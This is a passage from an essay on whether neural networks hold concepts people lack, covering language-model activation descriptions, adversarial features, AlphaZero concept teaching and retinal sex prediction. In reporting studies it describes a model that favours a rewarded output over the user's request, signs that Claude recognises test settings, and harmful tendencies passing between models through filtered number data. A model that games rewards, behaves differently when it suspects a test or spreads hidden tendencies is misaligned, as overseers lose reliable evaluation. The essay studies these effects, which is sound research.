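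Yet the descriptions were also very informative. Another language model that saw only a description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description includes the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell", which are both wrong, but a reader would correctly gather that the text had just given somebody's real name.

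### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these errors follow from what reconstruction measures. A description can be good enough to pick out an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description with two halves. The first links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second explains it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If we replaced the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new words shifted the reconstructed activation.

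By contrast, in an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They thought one of the model's intermediate states represented Texas, so they replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what that intermediate state did, the intervention would probably have failed.

One result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this argument. Deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that truth does improve the score. But the effect was noisy, and all the claims were about the text. Šekrst and Geld reply that nobody tested claims about the model's own thinking. They add that deleting false claims on a related topic hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false claims on unrelated topics, as we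 would expect if closeness to the right topic improves the score.

They seem right about the score, but the rhyme experiment doesn't depend on it. It is harder to say how much such an experiment establishes. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, because the same change would affect any of these in the same way.

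Some readings of a network can't be checked against a known answer, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Claude's internal activity showed signs that it suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of conversations with real users. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Some state inside the model evidently differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that only responded to artificial-sounding prompts would show the same pattern, so these results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

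One way to make the descriptions more accurate is to change the reconstruction task, as Lek and colleagues did. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The description therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, and the verbaliser gets no reward for it. In their version, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to clean it up, so ruling out east and west helps. Across the three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%.

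In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded the verbaliser for true claims during a short final stage of training, which made its claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they had tried this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. But the judge that gave the reward could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised, so this method doesn't address the claims that worry Šekrst and Geld.

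Bazzani and Mossing also found that reconstruction is an unreliable guide to when to stop training. As reconstruction continued to improve, the descriptions became less useful for working out how a model had solved a mathematics problem or when a passage of prose had been written. Even so, the tool recovers information that is hard to get by asking the model. Qwen3-8B, another small model, was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself.

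None of these autoencoders can leave a description blank when English has no suitable word. If a state in a language model stood for something like the bank's unnamed spending pattern, the verbaliser might mention groceries, late evenings and small amounts. The reconstructor could perhaps identify the state from those details, and the reader would have a fluent paragraph with no sign that a concept was missing.

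## Judging whether a network has concepts that people lack

A fluent description can hide a missing concept, so investigators need other evidence that a network uses concepts people lack. They also need to decide what would count as evidence, because a concept can be "alien" in several senses.

### Kinds of strangeness

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. An emerald examined today is both green and grue. A network might group things in ways at least this odd, and Eklund accepts that people might be unable in practice to learn some of the groupings. But "grue" is an ordinary predicate, a word that is true of some things and false of others, so for Eklund a language isn't alien just because it contains such words. The bank's unnamed spending pattern is odd only in this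 way, because each applicant either has it or doesn't.

Eklund reserves "alien" for differences in structure. In a simple English sentence, a name picks out a thing and a predicate describes it. Agustín Rayo has described a language in which no word works like a name or a predicate. Its words all belong to one category, and its sentences pick out sets of possible situations much as coordinates pick out a point. Sometimes such a difference is only superficial. "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but a community could pair names this way to mean that Socrates and Plato are the same person, which English speakers can also say.

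A representation might also be neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's outputs could be constraints on probabilities, or rules for updating some record. Suppose a state in the loan network makes the later layers double the odds of default, whatever those odds were. Odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, become 2 to 4, a 33% chance. The state doesn't describe the applicant, so it can't be true or false, but anyone can understand what it does. A predicate with ten thousand clauses has an ordinary structure, but nobody could use it. How unusual a representation's structure is therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to understand.

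Eklund thinks that languages with alien structure are possible, mainly because he has found no convincing argument against them. The idea that any trained network uses one is much more speculative. Eklund points out that a system that learns by general methods could write sentences that look like English but have a different structure underneath. However, such a system could also learn English's own structure.

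It also matters whether people lack a concept now or could never have it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had ideas about hunting that nobody understands today. Pierucci and colleagues are looking for distinctions that no available human concept captures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" more strictly, for concepts that people couldn't grasp even with effort, translation and good explanations. Chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero, so people can lack a concept today without it being alien in this sense.

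### More distinctions than descriptions

Let M be the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and let H be the subset that people can adequately match to a concept of their own. Pierucci and colleagues call the remainder, X = M \ H, the model's *xeno-representations*. Their counting argument is about the far larger set of all distinctions definable among the model's possible internal states.

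A distinction here is any way of dividing the states into two groups. If activations can take infinitely many values, there are so many distinctions that even an infinite list would leave some out. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and an infinite list could include them all. So some distinctions have no description.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network running on one has finitely many states, and we could in principle describe any group of states by listing its members, though the list could be very long. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to divide those states into two groups. With an alphabet of 30 characters, we can write fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ strings of up to 100 characters, so almost none of these divisions can be described in 100 characters or fewer.

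None of this shows that X contains anything, because most of these distinctions are arbitrary and no model uses them. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up the ten signals, each with its own weight, and switches on above some threshold. Across all choices of weights, it could draw fewer than 10²⁴ of the 10³⁰⁸ distinctions. Further layers can draw more complicated ones, but a trained network draws only those that its weights produce.

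The argument has a more basic gap. It counts mathematics and computer code as descriptions, and the file containing a network's weights is a finite description of everything the network computes. In this sense, every distinction that a real network uses already has a description. Lucie's bank had such a file and still couldn't answer her question. People may lack a description they can understand, and counting strings doesn't show whether they lack one.

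### Finding a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined range of inputs.
2. Changing the structure affects the model's computation or behaviour in a specific way, which a random change of similar size does not.
3. The available methods of interpretation give weak or conflicting accounts of the structure, although the structure itself is stable.

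They recommend searching for candidates on one set of data and testing them on another, because anyone who compares enough structures with enough effects will find some striking match by chance.

The second test is already useful. The loan applicants' spending pattern would fail it, because blurring the information about the pattern changed almost nothing. The third test is weaker because it measures how badly interpreters have done so far. The networks that multiply modulo 113 might well have passed all three tests until somebody relabelled the numbers by their exponents.

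Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. One is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how to read a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call this "a violated expectation", while the model tracks something more specific that these cases share. Another example is a feature that raises the probability that distant words in a text share a particular letter. This would be a bizarre thing for a model to represent, but easy to state once somebody had noticed it.

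One reason for the lack of real examples may be how researchers search. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) examines several common methods. Network dissection compares the image regions that activate a neuron with a fixed list of concepts, so it can't detect a concept that isn't on the list. If people inspect the regions themselves, they may see an aeroplane where the network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Another method lets users define a concept with their own examples, which requires them to have the concept already. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of unfamiliar concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found extraterrestrial life. Their explanation is that researchers mostly look for familiar concepts, and the limits of these methods support it.

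But language models learn mostly from human writing, and people's judgements then shape them further, so we should expect many of their concepts to be familiar anyway. Pierucci and colleagues accept this too. We can't use researchers' discoveries to decide which explanation is right, because both predict them. It makes sense to also look at networks that learn from something other than text, such as photographs.

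### Patterns in photographs that people do not see

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. In a famous case, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that people wouldn't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks make such mistakes because they rely on real patterns in the data that people don't see. Many researchers had thought of the mistakes as flaws in the networks.

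They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robust* if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every image:

Useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

Robust: average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

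For example, suppose there are equal numbers of dogs and cats, and a feature is +1 for 90% of the dogs and −1 for the other 10%, with the signs reversed for cats. The first average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is very useful. If an invisible change can always flip its sign, the second average is −1, so the feature isn't robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over features that nobody can see.

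To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph almost invisibly so that a trained network would put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture that looks like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

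| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, with new categories chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, with each category always changed to the same other one | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most impressive, even though it has the lowest score. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to us will call real dogs cats. The new network must instead have learned to recognise dogs from something that the alterations had added to the pictures labelled "dog".

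Eric Wallace objected that this network could have learned indirectly from the correct labels, because the network used to make the alterations had been trained on them. According to a paper Buckner wrote before the one on forward-looking content, Ilyas and colleagues conceded the point but replied that only the non-robust features could have passed this knowledge on. Their reply answers the objection but leaves open what these features are.

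Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be *artefacts*, regular patterns that come from the interaction between an instrument and the world. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, although the horn hasn't changed. The drop misleads us if we take it for a fact about the horn, but weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate speeds. An artefact can therefore be good evidence without being a property of the thing we are studying. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives this suggestion some support. It found that non-robust features were much less useful under training methods that don't rely on labels, so they may be shortcuts that suit one way of training.

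Some adversarial examples don't use a predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. So fooling a network isn't enough to show that it has found a hidden pattern.

Buckner also connects the debate with Goodman's puzzle about why scientists should investigate whether emeralds are green and not whether they are grue. Quine answered that evolution has given us a sense of similarity that usually picks out useful groupings. Networks don't share that evolutionary history, so they may group things differently. But Quine also expected scientists in mature fields to abandon this inborn sense wherever something else worked better. If a network's odd grouping led to better predictions, scientists might have good reason to adopt it.

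### How invisible are they?

People do respond a little to some of these alterations. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw altered images only briefly, and the alterations biased their answers towards the category the attack targeted. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people.

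*Humans can decipher adversarial images* claimed that people can anticipate which labels a machine will give such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* controlled for which images were used and which answers people could pick, and found that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

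The size of the gap also depends on how people train the network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes to images hardly affect human judgements when designed with an ordinary network, but those designed with a network trained to resist attacks strongly disrupt them. Some training methods evidently produce features much closer to human ones. Ilyas and colleagues similarly concluded that people have to build human preferences into training if they want explanations that are both faithful and understandable, because an ordinary network works partly through features people can't see, and a faithful explanation would have to include them.

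These experiments are strong evidence that networks use information people don't notice, but much weaker evidence that networks have concepts people couldn't form. Physicists understand infrared light, for example, though nobody can see it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with visible ones, and look meaningless only when an attack isolates them. If so, people may be able to work out what many of these features are.

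### X-rays, brains and lists of numbers

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) reported a similarly surprising result. Networks trained on X-rays and other scans could predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, they scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although clinical experts can't tell race from such images. Body mass index, disease and breast density explained little of this success. The networks still did well on images that the researchers had filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

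Race is a human category, so the puzzle was what evidence the networks used to predict it from X-rays. William Lotter explained part of this in 2024. He found that technical factors in how hospitals took and processed the X-rays influenced the networks' predictions, and that these factors partly reflected differences between patient groups in the original data. People already understand such factors, which include contrast settings. These factors don't explain everything, but the case shows that when a network predicts something nobody can see in an image, there may be an ordinary explanation outside the image.

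Comparisons with brains give a different kind of evidence. For years, networks that recognised objects better also tended to better predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain that helps recognise objects. Linsley and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) that this trend had reversed. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they predicted these neurons less well and relied increasingly on different parts of the image from those the neurons responded to.

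This resembles the downward slope in Olah's conjecture, but it measures similarity to brains, and people can understand many things that work nothing like a brain. Linsley and colleagues also avoided the trade-off with a training method that rewards networks for using the same parts of an image as people do. And the trend may not extend to language, since an earlier comparison found that larger language models were structurally more similar to recordings of human brain activity.

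In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and used it to generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. When prompted for a favourite animal, this copy output "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

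The numbers probably don't contain a message in a code that people can't read, because the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. A capable model should be able to learn such a code whatever weights it started from. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same weights, a small enough step of training one to imitate the other's outputs brings it closer to the other model overall, or at least no further away, whatever those outputs are about. The preference that passes between the models is a familiar one, and it passes because both models encode it in the same way. The experiment does show that people can't find out everything a model will learn by reading its training data.

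### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

If the world strongly favours certain concepts, any capable learner might find them, including people. The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024). Landau and Keren explain that the paper compares models much as Churchland suggested, by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Larger and more capable models matched better, even when one handled images and the other text, so Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are all approaching the same representation of reality.

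It is unclear how good the match is. The best score Huh and colleagues reported between vision and language models was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether that was high. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarities, most of the evidence for similarity in the overall arrangement disappeared, but inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another. Similarly, two maps could show the same villages next to each other but give the country different shapes. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker view, that models share these neighbour relationships, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

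Even perfect agreement between models would not show that people share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on a distinction that no human concept captures, and adversarial examples may already illustrate this. An image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data. Ilyas and colleagues propose that this happens because the networks learn similar non-robust features, which people hardly notice. They trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

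The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world has features that lead almost any mind, human or artificial, to similar concepts. For example, a gas has far too many molecules for anyone to track, but most of what matters about it from a distance depends on a few quantities such as its temperature and pressure, so any efficient learner has reason to represent those. The hypothesis could explain why networks so often learn familiar concepts, but it doesn't imply that they learn only familiar ones, since people may not have found every natural abstraction yet.

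*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that whether an advanced system develops concepts people lack will depend on the type of concept. There may be no better way to classify everyday objects such as dogs than by the features people use, so a more advanced system would have little reason to classify them differently. The essay predicts new concepts in physics and mathematics, because people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts in those fields with better ones. It also predicts that systems will invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, as people invented "pawn" for chess. The computing power needed to develop new concepts might hold a system back, but the essay predicts that this will matter less as systems advance.

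The prediction about physics and mathematics seems right. The prediction about dogs is less secure, because the networks in the relabelling experiment recognised ordinary animals from features that people don't use. That prediction may still hold for systems that must handle deliberately altered images, since they can't rely on features that an adversary can flip.

### Could people understand anything that generalises?

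Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a more hopeful conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which doesn't require networks and people to start with the same concepts. It applies to systems that contain implicit explanations of the world, as they think networks do when they learn to generalise rather than merely memorise. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour if the system belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is the same but covers only most of the important behaviour. People may use memory aids, other tools and good explanations, and take as long as they need.

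Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, but they do offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind that can explain things in general can similarly understand any other mind of the same class. They also point out that interpretability depends on at least the weak version of the conjecture, because researchers can't explain a model to people who are unable to understand most of what matters in it. This is a good reason to investigate the conjecture, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

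The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because people can simulate a system by following its steps without understanding it. They can already follow every step of any artificial network, just as the child who will never understand why the chess player resigned can still copy each move of the demonstration. The conjecture also depends on complexity classes that nobody has yet defined. It is true by definition if a class includes only systems whose explanations people can follow. If a class instead includes every network that generalises, the conjecture is a substantial claim, but the analogy gives it little support.

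The word "most" is another problem with the weak version. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by, for instance, the share of variance that an explanation accounts for, but an explanation could account for 95% of a model's behaviour and still miss the one state that matters in an emergency.

Non-robust features would make a good test of the conjecture. The networks that learned from mislabelled pictures went on to recognise photographs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the pictures. The conjecture implies that people can come to understand how the networks did this, and it would gain support if researchers could describe these features as something other than a long list of pixels.

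Mathematics may soon provide harder tests. In September 2026, a system of about ten thousand OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will continue to understand machine discoveries readily or will increasingly verify results before understanding them. A proof that mathematicians had checked but could not understand after years of work would count against Explanatory Optimism but would not refute it, because the conjecture sets no limit on how long understanding may take.

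## Learning concepts from a network

People can't translate a network's concept if they have no matching concept. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could instead find a concept of their own that comes close enough (*bridging*) or acquire the network's concept (*integration*).

### Near matches

People rely on bridging when they talk to each other. Gottlob Frege thought that two speakers rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name but can still communicate if the senses are similar. Partial overlap can help too. A description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows, but a listener still learns something about it.

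Connecting a network's representations to human concepts is harder when the two have different kinds of content. Cappelen and Dever use the word "ouch" to show how such a connection might still work. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so it is neither true nor false, while "I am in pain" is a report and can be false. Neither translates the other, but someone who hears "ouch" and takes it as a report will understand most of what matters.

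We can treat the state that doubles the odds of default in the same way. It roughly corresponds to the statement that this applicant's record is twice as likely to come from a defaulter as from someone who repays. If that statement is true, doubling the odds is correct.

To find such matches, Cappelen and Dever would again ask what purpose the network's content serves and look for a human content that could serve the same purpose.

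### Borrowed words

To integrate the concept, the bank could call applicants who activate the unexplained state in its network "gloobish", a word Cappelen and Dever made up. This may be harder than it looks, because the word could get its meaning in two ways.

With *semantic deference*, "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the network picks out", so the network is part of the meaning. With *metasemantic deference*, the network only determines which property the word stands for. If the state represents the unnamed spending pattern, "gloobish" just means having that pattern, and people could still be gloobish after the bank scrapped the network.

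Semantic deference is easy to achieve but gives people very little understanding, as with the earlier word for "whatever this state detects". For example, we could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek could then use the word without learning anything about the anger of Achilles.

Metasemantic deference would make the concept part of our language, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that it is always possible. Deferring to someone may involve believing that they know more than we do, and an AI system may not know anything. Deferring to a system may also be the wrong way to acquire its contents. If those contents depend on causal contact with other users, people could acquire them by interacting with the system for long enough. If they depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, the system may be unable to take part in those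 conventions.

The worry about knowledge seems the weaker of the two, because a word can get its meaning through an instrument that has no knowledge. When Wilhelm Röntgen named X-rays in 1895, nobody knew what they were, but the name still referred to them.

People can successfully defer to a network about what a word means and still understand little of the concept. An employee who says "Lucie is gloobish" may be saying something true about her spending, yet be unable to recognise the pattern in the next applicant's bank statements. The word is still useful for research, since the bank can study whether gloobish applicants change jobs more often or pay their rent late. But to understand the concept, the employee would at least need to apply it to new cases without consulting the network. Researchers have tested whether people can do something like this in chess.

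### Human ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked in its network for concepts that people already had. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions to predict, for example, whether a player still had both bishops, or how a conventional chess program would rate the safety of the king.

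The probes recovered many of these concepts, and did much better than probes on an untrained network. Accuracy typically rose quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, accuracy usually levelled off about halfway through the layers. The piece values AlphaZero learned were also similar to those in chess textbooks.

However, McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they isolated in the later layers. Those layers might have been selecting a move or computing something that was not on the researchers' list.

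Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a different chess network, a transformer, for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deep ones. They describe the deep layers as alien, but probes for six familiar concepts can't show what those layers contain instead.

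### Searching for concepts that nobody had listed

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and to teach these concepts to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that a direction in the network's activations can represent a concept.

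AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones, and the researchers looked for what set the preferred line apart:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The right move in these positions probably depended on something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
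2. For each position, they recorded the network's activations along the preferred line and along several inferior lines.
3. They calculated the simplest list of numbers, *v*, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the inferior lines at every step.

In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁ subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of an inferior one. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. If every entry were zero, the inequality would hold trivially, so a working version needs a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the scores. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

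Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 2, 4) on an inferior one. Their dot products with the vector (1, 0, 0) are 5 and 2, so that vector could represent something that led AlphaZero to choose the preferred line. But so could (0, 0, −1), because its dot products are −1 and −4, and the preferred line still scores higher. Comparing more steps and more inferior lines rules out many of these alternatives.

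This procedure produced many vectors that were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether another network could learn the concept. They found other positions in AlphaZero's games where the same vector favoured the preferred line, and used these as examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

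For the concepts shown in the paper, the students learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they also became better at playing random positions than students who had trained on random positions. The examples may therefore have improved the students' chess in general, so this test is weaker evidence that each set taught one particular concept.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network thousands of positions from its own games and thousands from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from an equal number of directions from each set:

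Novelty = error using grandmasters' games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. A positive result means the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but people might understand an idea they seldom play. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Schut (2025) notes that people often choose safer moves because they have limited time and energy.

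### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all grandmasters who had won world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterward tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

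| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The journal article prints the last grandmaster's second score as 7 out of 15, but its own percentages and those in the thesis fit 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight after the lesson, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles and averaging 0.85, would give a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average gain would then be less than three times its standard error, instead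 of seven times. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published standard error implies.

A bigger problem is that nobody tested the grandmasters on concepts they had not been taught. Schut acknowledges that they might have learned something more general, such as to look for the kind of move a computer would make. Schut doubts that this mattered much, because top players already work with chess programs all the time. But the student networks did improve on random positions, so the possibility is worth testing. Researchers could teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and then test each one on all the concepts.

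The scores might also understate what the grandmasters learned. After the lesson, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played something else, which counted as wrong. The researchers tried to teach people only about a tenth of the concepts they had found, so we don't know how many of the others people could learn.

One grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles for a concept to solving two. In one of the early puzzles, this player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move.

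Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and a plan in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They tried a form of bridging by calculating which named human concepts tended to occur in the same positions, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. But the full map contained 29% of all possible links between concepts, so any one link is little help in working out what the concept means. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they could recognise some new cases without having a word for what those cases shared, whereas the bank employee has a word but can't recognise new cases.

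### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

One of the clearest examples outside games involves photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists normally can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted sex from them with a score of 0.97, on the same scale used for the networks that predicted race from X-rays.

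Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated this result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained a network that scored 0.93. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024), it classified 86.5% of photographs correctly, but only 78.6% of those from an outside source.

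People already had the concept of sex but couldn't see signs of it in the retina. Features that doctors can already measure carry some of this information. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes earlier work that combined the paths of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colours around it in a formula, which scored about 0.78 for young adults. Women's optic discs, for example, tended to be more oval. This doesn't show that the networks use the same features, or that a doctor could judge them by eye.

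In 2023, Delavari and colleagues tested whether doctors could learn from a network to tell men's retinas from women's. They used visualisations of what influenced the network's decisions to identify 14 possible differences. Five held up on new photographs, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance and did much better after the training.

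This is stronger evidence of learning than the chess study provides, because the researchers could describe what they were teaching and the correct answer was the patient's actual sex rather than the network's prediction. But the doctors may have learned only some of the signs that the network used.

### New words for a model's concepts

The retinal signs were easy to describe with existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will often need new words for a machine's concepts. A long description might capture such a concept, but it would be awkward to repeat, and it wouldn't combine with other words as easily as "house" does in "houseboat". A new word also discourages people from assuming that the machine's concept is the same as theirs. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model.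 That name suggests that the neuron responds to sentiment as people understand it, which an invented name would not.

Their method teaches a new word to a language model:

1. They add the word to the model's vocabulary. Like every other word, it gets an *embedding*, the list of numbers that the model starts from when the word appears.
2. They write prompts that contain the word, and pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one.
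3. Training changes only the new embedding, to make the model favour the preferred answers. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't include the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a model from Google. Two of their new words conveyed human concepts to the model, and one of these made it follow instructions about length. In their tests, the original model never met the requirements for long answers, but it met them much more often when the prompt included the new word.

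The researchers used another word to request varied answers. When they asked the original model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7. Even with 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen number, whereas ten random guesses would give a 69% chance. With the new word, its guesses became much more varied.

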